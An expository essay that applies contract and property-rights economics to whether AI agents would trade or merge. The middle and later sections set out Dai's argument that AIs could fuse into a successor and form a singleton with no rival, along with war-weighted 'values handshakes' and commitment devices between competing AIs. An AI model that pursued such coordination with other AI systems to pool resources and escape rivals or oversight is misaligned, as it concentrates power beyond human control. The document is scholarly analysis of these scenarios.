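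Suppose a seller can spend 8 on tools that cut its own production cost from 14 to 2, for a unit that the buyer values at 20. The net gain is again 4. If the two bargain afterwards, the seller keeps only 6, half of the saving, so it doesn't buy the tools. If they agree on a price of 15 beforehand, it keeps all 12 and buys them. The court only has to check that the seller delivered and the buyer paid.

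A fixed order is less suitable when the parties don't yet know whether the trade will be worthwhile. Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1995 that an option contract can work in this case if a court can verify delivery. The contract lets the seller choose whether to deliver at a set price. A higher price makes delivery more likely and gives the seller more reason to cut its costs, so the parties set the price to make this incentive exactly strong enough. The buyer receives the rest of the gain, which gives it the right incentive too.

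Aaron Edlin and Stefan Reichelstein found in 1996 that renegotiation can even help. Suppose the buyer will want either two units or none, with equal probability, and signs a contract for one. If the buyer wants two, the seller keeps the full saving of 12 on the unit in the contract and half the saving on the other, or 18 in total. If the buyer wants none, it pays the seller to cancel the order. Cheaper production makes the order more profitable to the seller, so the seller can ask for 6 more to give it up. On average, the seller gains 12 from the tools, which is also the average saving to the two parties together, so it will buy the tools whenever they cost less than 12. Edlin and Reichelstein showed that when only one party invests, such contracts can give it the right incentive under either of two common legal remedies for breach. Getting both parties to invest efficiently is harder, but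 possible in some cases if courts order the parties to perform the contract instead of paying damages.

A fixed price discourages investments that one side pays for and the other benefits from. A seller who receives the same amount for any unit has no reason to adapt it to the buyer's needs. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch called these investments cooperative in a 1999 article. They showed that if an investment is cooperative enough and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, they can do no better with a contract than without one.

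Suppose the buyer has an option to take the component for 21. If the parties could not renegotiate, the buyer would take an adapted unit, worth 22, and refuse an unadapted one, worth 10. The seller would therefore adapt and net 13, which it could share with the buyer through an advance payment. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and then reopen talks, the two will split the 22 evenly. The seller then gets 11 for an adapted unit and again nets 3. It would get 5 for an unadapted one.

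The examples so far assume that the parties can pay each other whatever they agree. Hart describes a case where they can't. A manager owes a lender $80 but has only $40. Her project will earn $100 next year and then end, while the lender could sell the project's equipment for $60 today. Both would gain if he waited and took most of next year's earnings. But she can keep those earnings for herself, and by then the equipment will be worthless, so he will have nothing to threaten her with. He therefore sells the equipment now, and the extra $40 that the project would have earned is lost. A fused agent would finish the project, since it would have nobody to repay.

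### Contracts about the indescribable

Property-rights theory assumes that the parties cannot describe in advance the decisions they will face, but can work out what those decisions will earn them, because they choose their investments on that basis. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that these two assumptions conflict. Agents who can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the physical details later, as long as they have a way to make each other tell the truth then.

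Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a simple scheme for this. Applied to the component, whose value both parties learn but no court can check, it might run as follows:

1. The buyer announces what the unit is worth to it, and the price is 6 less than that.
2. If the buyer announces 10, the seller may challenge it. The buyer must then pay the seller a fine of 20 and choose whether to buy the unit for 16 or go without.
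3. If the buyer takes the unit, the challenge succeeds, because nobody would pay 16 for something worth 10. If the buyer declines, the challenge fails and the seller pays 40 to an outsider.

Suppose the unit is worth 22 and the buyer announces 10, hoping to pay only 4. The seller will challenge. The buyer's best response is then to pay the fine and take the unit for 16, so it loses 14, whereas it would have gained 6 by being honest. If the unit is in fact worth 10, the buyer will decline to pay 16, and a seller who challenges will lose 20 overall. The buyer is therefore honest and the seller makes no false challenges. An adapted unit sells for 16 and an unadapted one for 4. The seller nets 8 by adapting and 4 by not adapting, so it adapts, and neither party pays a fine.

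Maskin and Tirole proved a general result of this kind, which economists call the irrelevance theorem. If the parties can attach probabilities to their possible payoffs, they usually lose nothing by being unable to describe future events. In one of the exceptions they describe, a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he didn't. Parties who foresaw this could agree to pay for blue widgets. If they didn't foresee it, they couldn't design a scheme that reveals the colour afterwards, because the colour affects nobody's payoff. Maskin and Tirole noted that existing models of incomplete contracts hardly ever relied on such cases.

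The theorem also deals with only one cause of incomplete contracts. Maskin lists two others: facts that a court cannot check and the cost of writing everything down. He doesn't claim that the parties can always do as well as they would with a complete contract.

### The reply: renegotiation and complexity

Maskin's scheme works only if the fine of 40 goes to an outsider. Suppose the buyer lies about a unit worth 22, the seller challenges, and the buyer refuses to buy. The seller then owes the outsider 40. But the two can cancel the contract and share the 40 they would save. The seller gives the buyer 20, which offsets the first fine, and they trade the unit for 11. The buyer ends up with 11, more than it would have earned by being honest, and the seller nets 3. Similarly, a seller who didn't adapt can make a false challenge and end up with 5. The original hold-up problem therefore returns.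 Making the fine payable to the buyer wouldn't help, because the buyer would then have even more reason to make a valid challenge fail.

Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, showed how serious this difficulty can become. In his model, only one of n possible trades will turn out to be efficient, and the parties cannot prevent renegotiation. As n grows, the result under any contract approaches what the parties would get if they could contract only once the efficient trade is known. Part of the reason is that parties who name one design in advance will be right half the time if there are two possibilities but almost never if there are a thousand, so with many possibilities the contract gives an investor very little protection.

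Hart and Moore (1999) replied to Maskin and Tirole the same year in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, with a related model in which contracts achieve nothing.

Maskin and Tirole doubted that rational parties have to accept renegotiation. The parties could publicly register a contract with a clause that lets either of them reveal any second contract and collect a large penalty from the other. Neither would then dare to sign a second contract. But Hart pointed out to them that the parties might get around such a clause by trading through a middleman.

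Maskin and Tirole also found that the scheme can survive renegotiation if the parties dislike risk. Instead of paying an outsider, a party whose challenge fails tosses a coin with its partner for a large sum. The partner gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to spoil a valid challenge, but the toss still punishes the challenger. Suppose a challenger has 100 and its utility is the square root of its wealth. An even chance of 200 or nothing is only as good as a certain 50, so the toss hurts as much as a fine of 50. The challenger could try to negotiate its way out before the toss, but if the stakes are high enough, even that would cost too much for a false challenge to be worthwhile. The toss would not punish an agent that is indifferent to risk, and an agent whose utility grows with the square of its resources, like those Tomasik considered, would welcome it.

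Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, argued that the bargaining assumptions in Hart and Moore's 1999 model let one side extort money by threatening to do something that would hurt both. The buyer with the option at 21 makes such a threat, since refusing an adapted unit would lose it a profit of 1. If the seller can ignore such threats, a simple buyer's option works however complex the environment is.

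Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, reached a similar result for a range of models that includes Segal's and Che and Hausch's. One party sets the terms of trade, and the other can accept them at any time. The negotiations can then have several outcomes, and the prospect of a better or worse one can reward or punish the investor. This works only if both sides expect the same outcome.

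Hart was not satisfied with his side's defence. By 2017, he thought it relied on the strong assumptions that both parties were indifferent to risk, could not use an outsider, and could always renegotiate once more. He also knew of no real contract that used a scheme like Maskin and Tirole's. He saw no reason why fully rational parties would leave such schemes out of their contracts, so he concluded that people are not fully rational. He also mentioned work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which found that the schemes can fail if the parties are even slightly unsure about what they both know.

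Hart and Moore had by then developed another theory, in which people resent outcomes that seem unfair and retaliate by doing a worse job. Hart tested it with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder in a laboratory experiment. The seller's cost was 10 in most rounds and 16 in the others. Buyers could fix the price at about 10, which ruled out trade when the cost was high, or keep the right to choose any price up to 16. Retaliation also cost the seller money, so if everyone had been fully rational, sellers would not have retaliated and buyers would have kept this right. But many sellers with flexible contracts retaliated when their cost was low, even though the buyers offered them more than 10. Fixed-price contracts produced little retaliation and earned the buyers more. Human contracts may therefore be simple partly because people take offence, which is no reason to expect simple contracts between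 other kinds of agent.

### What this means for fusion

If Maskin and Tirole are right, the inability to foresee everything is not enough to justify merging, although the usual hold-up argument starts there. Two agents who can predict their payoffs well can leave the physical details for later, so better foresight makes contracts more useful and fusion less necessary. Better foresight helps much less with facts that no enforcer can check. To contract around those, the agents must know each other's values precisely and be able to stop renegotiation from undoing the penalties. Otherwise, a fused agent can still make investments that separate agents would avoid.

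Better checking can unexpectedly lead to larger firms. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied who owned the lorries in American trucking. Drivers who own their lorries have a good reason to drive them carefully. When on-board computers allowed companies to check how their lorries were driven, the companies had less need for this incentive, and fewer drivers owned their lorries. Better contracts thus moved the industry towards common ownership, though not towards fusion.

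In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) expect that as AI makes it cheaper to combine services from different suppliers, firms will break up, but that costly checking will limit how far this goes. A company may buy document extraction from a supplier but keep audit sign-off in-house, because someone has to answer for the result. They illustrate this theory but do not test it.

### Residual control over AI agents

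Economists have also begun to apply property-rights theory to AI agents that work inside people's online accounts. A shopper may want an agent to compare products and place orders through their existing account on a website. The contract between the shopper and the website may not settle whether this is allowed, so it matters who has the right to decide. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this as a bargain between the user, the agent's provider and the platform.

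If the platform can refuse any automated access, it can hold up the other two. The provider may spend a year adapting its agent to one website, and the platform may then demand most of the profit or block the agent. Expecting this, the provider may decide not to invest, like the chef on the skipper's yacht. If users have the right to bring in any agent, this threat is weaker, but the provider doesn't bear all the losses from the fraud, congestion or leaks of private data that its agent may cause, so it will spend too little on safety.

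Zhang and Xu suggest a conditional right as a compromise. The platform would have to admit an agent that passes certain checks, for example that the user has authorised it and can revoke its access, and that it leaves records for an audit. The platform could still shut out any other agent. In their simulations, this reduces the losses from both kinds of control, though they chose the parameter values for illustration rather than estimating them from a real dispute. In their model, control by users looks better where most of the value comes from adapting agents to what users want, and control by platforms where the main concern is protecting other people's privacy or the security of the system.

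## 2008: The argument that AIs would merge rather than trade

Economists from Coase to Hart assumed that people in a merged firm keep their own goals. On 16 July 2008, Dai considered what might happen without that assumption, in a short message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Unlike two companies, two AIs could build a new agent with exactly the goals they agreed on. Dai thought this might make merging much more attractive to them than trading.

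Nine years earlier, Dai had argued that Intel and Microsoft should sign a contract rather than merge. The economist Robin Hanson had described a model in which their merger had benefits but no costs. Hanson doubted that a contract could replace the merger, because Intel could secretly give discounts to a computer maker such as Dell. Dai (1999), in *Re: Merge Intel & Microsoft*, replied that such a contract should be no harder to enforce than others that need monitoring, such as patent licences.

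Hanson also pointed out that Microsoft's employees held Microsoft stock and so had no reason to care about Intel's stock. Dai suggested that each company could give stock options to the people who set prices at the other. An Intel manager with equal stakes in both companies would reject a price that earned Intel $5 million but cost Microsoft $8 million. For that decision, the manager would be maximising an equally weighted sum of the two companies' profits. Stock options can give people a little of this shared interest, whereas the agents described in the 2008 message would have no other interests.

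### Dai's argument

The message makes its case in five steps:

1. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves transaction costs, or merge, which avoids some of these but increases agency costs.
2. Two AIs face the same choice, but they can merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. They then transfer all their information and physical assets to it.
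3. The third AI has the agreed goals from the start, so it has no continuing agency costs. AIs that trade go on paying transaction costs for as long as they trade.
4. The founders need to check the third AI only once, while they are building it.
5. Any society of AIs may therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to oppose it. The singleton would maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions.

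The second step assumes that an AI's goals fit into a utility function. Dai had earlier argued against treating intelligence as only optimisation, because an intelligent agent might, for example, want answers to philosophical questions. The message suggests that once an AI has satisfied goals of this kind, its work on the remaining ones will look like optimisation. Satisfying them could take a long time. An AI that is still working out what it should want cannot yet write down its goals for a successor, and if it merges too early, nobody may be left to pursue the goals it left out.

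The third step holds only as long as every part of the new AI shares the agreed goals. If the new AI creates helpers whose goals differ slightly from its own, agency costs will return.

Dai thought checking a new AI during construction would be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. The two AIs building it can watch each other work on hardware they have both inspected, whereas an existing AI might display one program and run another. Researchers later studied how such checks could work, and whether they would make contracts easy enough to rely on that nobody needs to merge.

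But checking the new AI doesn't show whether each founder has handed over everything it owns. A founder that hides a factory gets the new AI's help and can still use the factory for itself. One suggestion in later forum discussions was to transfer the assets gradually. If two founders each have 100 units and take turns handing over one at a time, neither has ever given more than one unit more than the other. This protects a founder against a partner who stops halfway, but not against one with a hidden reserve.

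Extending the argument from two AIs to a whole society also requires more than repeated mergers between pairs. Suppose three equally strong AIs merge one after another, and the two parties to each merger get equal weight. The first two AIs end up with a quarter of the weight each and the third with half, so each would rather join last. They can avoid this by giving the first merged AI two-thirds of the weight in the second merger. But the AI still outside can hold out for more, as could anyone whose consent the chef needed in Hart and Moore's yacht example. Each merger must also save more resources than it uses, as in Coase's account of the firm. Dai's message doesn't show that this would hold for the last merger as well as the first, and Dai wrote only that a singleton "may be" the result. Forecasters returned to the question from 2019.

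### Minds that can only change themselves

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge into a new one but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined utility function. Dai called this "borgification", after the Borg, a collective mind in *Star Trek*. He thought it would work as well as merging if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. However, the process might stop when only two groups are left, because no third party would remain.

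The tree-planter and the well-digger show the danger of changing first. Suppose Agent 1, who wants trees, changes itself first and now values trees and wells equally. Its machine is better at digging, so it digs 30 wells. If Agent 2 breaks its promise and keeps its old goal, it digs another 10. The result is 40 wells and no trees, the same as if Agent 1 had kept a trading contract and Agent 2 had cheated.

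A trader in this position would stop digging wells once it noticed. The modified Agent 1 would keep digging, because 40 wells are worth more to it than the 10 trees and 10 wells they would get if it went back to planting. It would like Agent 2 to plant trees, but it has lost its selfish reason to retaliate. Each agent therefore wants the other to change first.

The process might even stop with three groups. The third could supervise a merger between the other two, but it would then face a single rival with the resources of both. Unless it expected to join the merged group on good terms, it might refuse to supervise or might do so dishonestly.

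This exception doesn't apply to AIs that can build a successor together, since each founder can inspect the new AI without an outsider's help. A singleton is therefore more likely if AIs can hand over their assets to a successor than if they can only edit themselves.

### A one-off cost against a recurring one

Dai's comparison is between a cost that the AIs pay once and costs that they pay repeatedly. Dai gave no formula, but a simple condition can illustrate it. Let c be what two agents lose in each period by dealing through contracts, including the deals they miss. Let k be the cost per period of running a merged agent, including any agency costs, and M the one-off cost of agreeing on the weights, building the successor, checking it and handing over the assets. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of saving one unit next period. Merging saves c − k in every period,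 starting now, so the total saving is

(c − k)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (c − k)/(1 − δ).

The agents should merge if M < (c − k)/(1 − δ). The numbers below are also only illustrations.

| Case | c | k | δ | Merge if M is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that build a successor with the agreed goals | 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 50 |
| A human firm with high agency costs | 3 | 2.8 | 0.95 | 4 |
| AIs with cheaper contracts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 10 |
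| More patient AIs | 3 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 250 |
| AIs that care little about the future | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The AIs and the human firm pay the same for contracts, but the AIs can afford to spend more than twelve times as much on merging because agency costs don't use up their savings every year. This is the core of Dai's argument, which doesn't require AIs to be bad at making contracts.

Merging is less attractive when the partnership is short. With the numbers in the first row, the saving is about 20 over ten periods, instead of 50, and only 2.5 for a single deal. Two AIs that meet once should trade, unless the contract is very expensive or impossible to enforce.

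As with Coase's telephone, better technology could favour either merging or trading. A reliable way to inspect another AI's program would reduce M, because the founders could check their successor more easily. It might also reduce c, because each AI could check whether the other will keep a promise. If c falls to 0.5, merging gains nothing even if M is zero.

### The risk of a bad successor

A successor with slightly wrong goals could be much worse than a broken contract. Let q be the probability that the founders build it badly and L the loss to them if they do. They should then merge only if

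M + qL < (c − k)/(1 − δ).

A 5% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 50, which uses up the whole saving in the first row of the table even if merging costs nothing else. If M is 20, the founders can accept a risk of up to 3%. The human firm saves only 4, so it could never accept a risk above 0.4%.

A loss of 1,000 is not extreme in this example. At a discount factor of 0.95, an income of 50 per period forever is worth 1,000, so a founder that earns 50 per period would be risking everything it has to save 2.5 per period. Contracts fail too, but a trader usually loses only what it has staked on one deal. A 5% chance in each period of losing 20 to a cheat adds 1 to c, which raises the most the AIs should pay for a merger from 50 to 70, a modest change compared with the effect of a small risk of losing everything.

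Dai's single check therefore has to be very reliable. In the example, reducing the risk from 5% to 1% is worth 40, so the founders might reasonably spend most of the expected saving on verification. The check must also cover how the successor will behave after it has learned more, rewritten parts of itself or met situations its founders never considered.

### Irreversibility

Founders that hand everything over cannot leave if the deal turns out badly, so waiting for better information can be worthwhile even when merging looks good on average.

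Suppose M is zero and there is a 5% chance that the design has a flaw which would cause a loss of 1,000. If the founders merge now, they expect to gain 50 and lose 50, so their expected net gain is zero. If one more period of tests would show for certain whether the flaw exists, they can wait and cancel the merger if it does. The merger is then worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 50, or about 45, where one factor of 0.95 is the chance that the design is sound and the other is the discount for waiting. Waiting one period loses only the 2.5 that the merger would have saved, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

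Fusion ends bargaining over hold-up only because no founder can leave. If each could take its assets back, as the founders might prefer, the problem would return. If Agent 1's machine became twice as productive after the merger, Agent 1 could threaten to leave unless the successor gave more weight to trees. The successor would have to renegotiate whenever one founder's position improved, and a founder that expected this might refuse to let the successor adapt its machine to the other's needs.

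An exit could still be useful during a trial period, when the founders are most likely to discover mistakes in the design. It would work best if, during the trial, the successor made few investments that depended on both founders' assets. The founders would then face transaction costs for longer but run a smaller risk of a permanent mistake.

### A merger that one side would refuse

On 7 September 2008, Dai described two cases in which AIs would refuse the merger that the first message had proposed. In one, an AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both would fail if, for example, they fought a ruinous war or each took half the universe.

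Suppose a merged AI would have an 80% chance of reaching its target if it tried to make paperclips, and an 81% chance if it tried to make staples. If it weights the two goals equally, it rates paperclips at 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.400 and staples at 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, so it makes only staples and the paperclip AI gets nothing. If the paperclip AI knows this beforehand, it will refuse to merge.

Changing the weights only changes which AI refuses to merge. The merged AI makes staples if the weight on paperclips is below about 0.503 and paperclips if it is above that. At exactly the threshold it is indifferent between the two, and the weights give it no reason to treat the two original AIs fairly.

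Dai traced the problem to standard decision theory. Because expected utility is an average, an agent that maximises it can never rank an even chance of two outcomes above both of those outcomes. But the two founders need an even chance, since either certain outcome leaves one of them with nothing. Dai concluded that the standard idea of rationality was made for individuals and doesn't suit an AI that acts for a group.

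The problem doesn't depend on the sharp threshold at 60%. Suppose each AI's utility is the share of the universe it gets, and the universe is equally suitable for both items. A weight of 0.51 on paperclips then produces nothing but paperclips. The problem disappears if each extra piece of the universe is worth less than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of an AI's share, equal weights split the universe in half, and a weight of 0.6 gives paperclips about 69%. The AIs can then use the weights to reach any split they like.

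### A binding lottery

The founders can solve the problem by tossing a coin that both trust, then building a successor AI that pursues only the winner's goal. With the success rates above, the paperclip AI has a 40% chance of reaching its target and the staple AI 40.5%. Both prefer this to splitting the universe in half, which gives each of them nothing. The founders and the successor all follow standard decision theory, since the founders choose the best gamble open to them and the successor has only one goal.

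Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, builds a similar lottery into the joint agent. Before its first action, the agent can use a random number to choose a plan, which it then follows permanently. At the balance point of 0.503, a coin toss between paperclips and staples still maximises a weighted sum, but so do many plans that one founder would reject. Critch lists this as a limit of the approach, because the weights alone may not guarantee each party at least what it could get without an agreement. One proposed remedy is to change the utility functions very slightly, so that the weights determine a single compromise.

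However, the lottery works only if the loser cannot back out. Suppose that in a war each AI would have a 30% chance of reaching its target, and there would be a 40% chance that both fail. Before the toss, each AI prefers the lottery because it offers about a 40% chance of reaching its target. After the toss, the loser has no chance if it cooperates and a 30% chance if it fights, so it will fight if it still can. Both AIs must therefore give up their weapons before they know who has won.

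The successor must also be unable to reconsider the result of the toss. Suppose it keeps both goals, with the weights that balanced them at the start. If the toss comes up paperclips and the successor later discovers that staples have become easier to make, it will switch to staples. To prevent this, the founders have to remove the losing goal from its utility function.

The lottery is therefore itself a commitment. If two separate AIs could make the result binding, they could toss the coin and let the winner use both sets of resources, without building anything new. A merger helps only if it is easier to verify that an AI has handed over its assets than to verify that it will keep a promise.

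Economists had discussed a related problem for decades. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that a group whose members share the same beliefs must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, if the group and its members all follow standard decision theory and the group respects unanimous preferences. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society with one indivisible good and two equally deserving people might reasonably prefer to toss a coin so that each has a fair chance. A common reply is that winning a fair toss and receiving the good as a favour are different outcomes, so a standard utility function can value them differently. The paperclip and staple AIs can agree to a toss without caring about fairness, because each would refuse anything worse for itself.

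### Founders who disagree about the facts

Dai's other case involves two AIs and an alien object that looks like a safe. Each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Alone, each would try its own combination, because the expected utility is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the 2 from spending the dollar elsewhere. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from a guess, and try neither, so the two AIs would refuse to merge. Critch showed that the joint agent should instead judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, while shifting weight towards the better predictor, like the robot with the cake. If each AI counts only the prize from its own combination, the joint agent then tries both. Suppose the AIs start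 with equal weights and the first AI's combination opens the safe. The first AI had given this a 90% chance and the second at most 10%, so the first now has at least nine times as much weight as the second.

In general, after the agent has made observations o, the ratio between the weights is

(w1/w2) × (P1(o)/P2(o)),

where w1 and w2 are the original weights and P1(o) and P2(o) are the probabilities that the two parties originally gave to those observations. If the parties have the same beliefs, the second fraction is always 1 and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, developed the result further.

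Critch's proof treats the parties' outlooks as two possible worlds, in each of which one party is right about the facts and its utility function is the one to maximise. The agent acts as though a hidden coin toss had decided which world it is in, with the original weights as the odds, and it updates those odds on what it sees. In this sense it follows standard decision theory after all. The trouble in the safe example came from averaging the AIs' beliefs separately from their goals, as a note at the end of Dai's July message had proposed.

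Even small disagreements can eventually shift almost all the weight. Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and the first gives a 60% chance to each event that occurs while the second gives it 40%. After ten such events, the ratio of their weights is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The second party, which agreed to the rule because it expected to be the better predictor, now has less than 2% of the weight.

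Critch and Russell note that such arrangements work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Under a contract, the second party in this example would have a strong reason to leave after the tenth event, but if it has fused, it has nothing left to withdraw. Fusion can therefore bind parties to bets that they might not honour as separate agents, though the loser would regret the bet.

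It is also debatable whether a joint agent should carry out such bets. When Alice and Bob bet on the cake's colour, one of them receives the whole cake, worth 30, and the other nothing, whereas two halves would be worth 40 in total. The bet looks good to both only because at least one of them is badly mistaken, a situation economists call spurious unanimity.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows how hard the problem is to avoid. Its framework requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does, and never to do so unless at least one member does. Under both conditions, the group can respect everyone's preferences only if all the members share a single set of probabilities. Two self-interested AIs might still insist on the bets, since each expects to win, but a joint agent that accepts them can leave its founders worse off overall. The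 founders could avoid this by sharing evidence until they agree on the facts.

Critch's theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes, but real founders might have reasons to hide their beliefs. A founder could exaggerate what it would get without a deal to demand a higher weight, or misstate its beliefs to make the agent's decisions seem more important to it. A founder with useful private information might also offer it in exchange for more weight. The founders would still have to solve these bargaining and asymmetric-information problems, though perhaps only once.

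### Values handshakes

In a later version of Dai's idea, which its supporters call a values handshake, the weights depend on each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose humans build an AI that wants paperclips, aliens in another galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet. If they fought, either could lose, or win but be left too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might destroy a great deal out of spite. If both predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, they can instead merge into an AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI can use each resource for whichever item it suits best, and it faces outsiders as a single agent.

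A 60–40 mix could mean several things. If utility is the quantity of each item and all resources suit both equally, a weight of 0.6 on paperclips produces only paperclips. To get 60% paperclips, the AIs would have to write that share into the successor's goals. If they want a 60% chance of a universe full of paperclips, they need a lottery. If each AI's utility grows as the square root of its share, a weight of about 0.55 on paperclips gives the 60–40 division.

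The odds of winning also don't determine a single peaceful split, which leaves room for bargaining. Suppose a war would destroy 30% of all resources and each AI's utility is proportional to what it ends up with. The paperclip AI expects 0.6 × 70% = 42% of the original resources from a war, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.4 × 70% = 28%. Both do better under any peaceful split that gives the paperclip AI between 42% and 72%. That range includes 60–40, which matches the odds of winning, and 57–43, which equally divides the 30% saved by avoiding war.

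Basing the weights on strength can also encourage both sides to arm. Suppose the paperclip AI can spend 10 on weapons and raise its chance of winning to 70%. If the remaining 90 is divided according to the odds, the paperclip AI gets 63 instead of 60, and the thumbtack AI gets 27 instead of 40. Supporters reply that the AIs can bargain before anyone builds weapons and base the weights on what each could build. This saves the 10, but it rewards an AI for being able to threaten others, even with weapons useful only for destruction.

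Secret strength can prevent an agreement. Suppose the two AIs are fighting over 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy only 10% of them. The paperclip AI has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 80%, so it expects 72 units from fighting. The thumbtack AI believes that its own chance is 40%, so it expects 36. A deal that satisfied both would take 108 units, but there are only 100. If war destroyed 30%, they would expect 56 and 28, a total of 84, and could make a deal despite their disagreement.

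The paperclip AI could reveal the weapon to prove its strength, but the thumbtack AI might then find a defence. One proposed solution is for the thumbtack AI to commit in advance to accept a smaller share if an inspection confirms the weapon. The paperclip AI would then have to verify a promise by an AI that already exists, which Dai had expected to be much harder than checking a new AI.

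## 2009 to 2019: Whether checkable promises make fusion unnecessary

Dai's argument for merging works only if the founders can check that their successor will pursue the agreed goals. AIs that can do this may also be able to check whether a partner will keep a promise. If so, they could trade under contracts that neither can break, while each keeps its own assets and goals. By Coase's benchmark, fusion would then add nothing. This objection depends largely on whether a new AI is much easier to check than an existing one, as Dai expected.

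### The commitment problem

In the 2019 discussion of *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, one participant argued that two sides go to war only if they disagree about who would win. Otherwise they would settle on the likely result and save the cost of fighting. A reply gave a counterexample. Country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, both sides know this, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could avoid the war by rolling a ten-sided die with the same odds. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from attacking anyway. B then escapes conquest only if it wins both the roll and the war, a chance of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10.

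Suppose the winner takes territory worth $100 trillion.

| | A expects ($ trillion) | B expects ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| War | 89 | 9 |
| A die roll that binds both | 90 | 10 |
| A die roll that B honours and A does not | 98.9 | 0.9 |

B would rather fight at once than accept a roll that A won't honour. B couldn't be trusted either, because after losing the roll it would get nothing by keeping its word and could expect $9 trillion from fighting. The two countries therefore go to war, although both know that rolling the die would be better. Compensation doesn't help, because if B surrenders in return for a payment, A can take the payment back once it controls the country.

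A peaceful division of the territory can sometimes hold without enforcement. If A has 90 and B has 10, A would expect only 89 from an attack and B only 9, so neither attacks. But if the extra land raised A's chance of winning a later war to 0.95, A would expect 94 from attacking, and B would have to let A have 94 to be safe. That would leave B with 6, less than the 9 it expects from fighting now. The political scientist James Fearon concluded that private information and commitment problems like this one are almost the only reasons for rationally led states to fight instead of settling.

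Fusion removes the party that could renege. If both countries hand their armies to one successor before it rolls the die, the loser has nothing left to fight with. The successor could also divide the territory 90 to 10 without worrying that A will become too strong. The handover is still dangerous, since a country that disarms first can't defend itself against the other, but that danger ends when the handover is complete, whereas a treaty has to hold for as long as either side keeps an army.

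Another participant in the discussion thought parents already do something similar when they raise a child together, and someone else pointed out that noble families arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts. Dai replied that people usually pass on their resources to their children as late as possible, whereas merging AIs would do so as soon as possible.

States also choose between looser and closer ties. Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, explained their choice with the same residual control rights that Grossman and Hart used for firms. These ties range from an alliance, in which each state keeps the right to decide whatever the treaty leaves open, to an empire, in which one state holds that right over both. Closer control reduces a state's expected losses from its partner's opportunism, but it costs more to govern. On this account, states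 should choose an alliance when betrayal is unlikely or would do little damage, and something closer to union when betrayal could be disastrous. Lake compared American relations with Western Europe after the Second World War to Soviet relations with Eastern Europe. Neither was fusion, because the governed countries kept their own aims, which is one reason empires are expensive to run.

### Programs that read each other

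Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players can make binding promises without a court if they act through computer programs. A program is a set of instructions that other programs can read. Suppose the tree-planter and the well-digger each submit this program to run their machine: "If the other program is identical to this one, serve the other agent's goal. Otherwise, serve your owner's goal."

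Each agent then gets 30. If one submits a different program, the other's program doesn't cooperate, and the agent that switched gets at most 10. Neither gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium. The agents cooperate even if they meet only once and have no reputation.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs like these can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, the most it can get when everyone else tries to hold it down. The threat point in the example is 10, so the even exchange is an equilibrium, but so is Agent 1's tougher deal of 36 trees and 12 wells. Mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, because the best reply to a program that always cheats is another that always cheats. Readable programs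 can enforce an agreement, but the agents still have to choose which one.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is also very fragile. It would reject a partner whose program did the same thing but had one extra space in the text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved partners would help a little, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

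Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two of them meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and mutual cheating looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. In fact they cooperate. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

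1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will.
2. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both do cooperate.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

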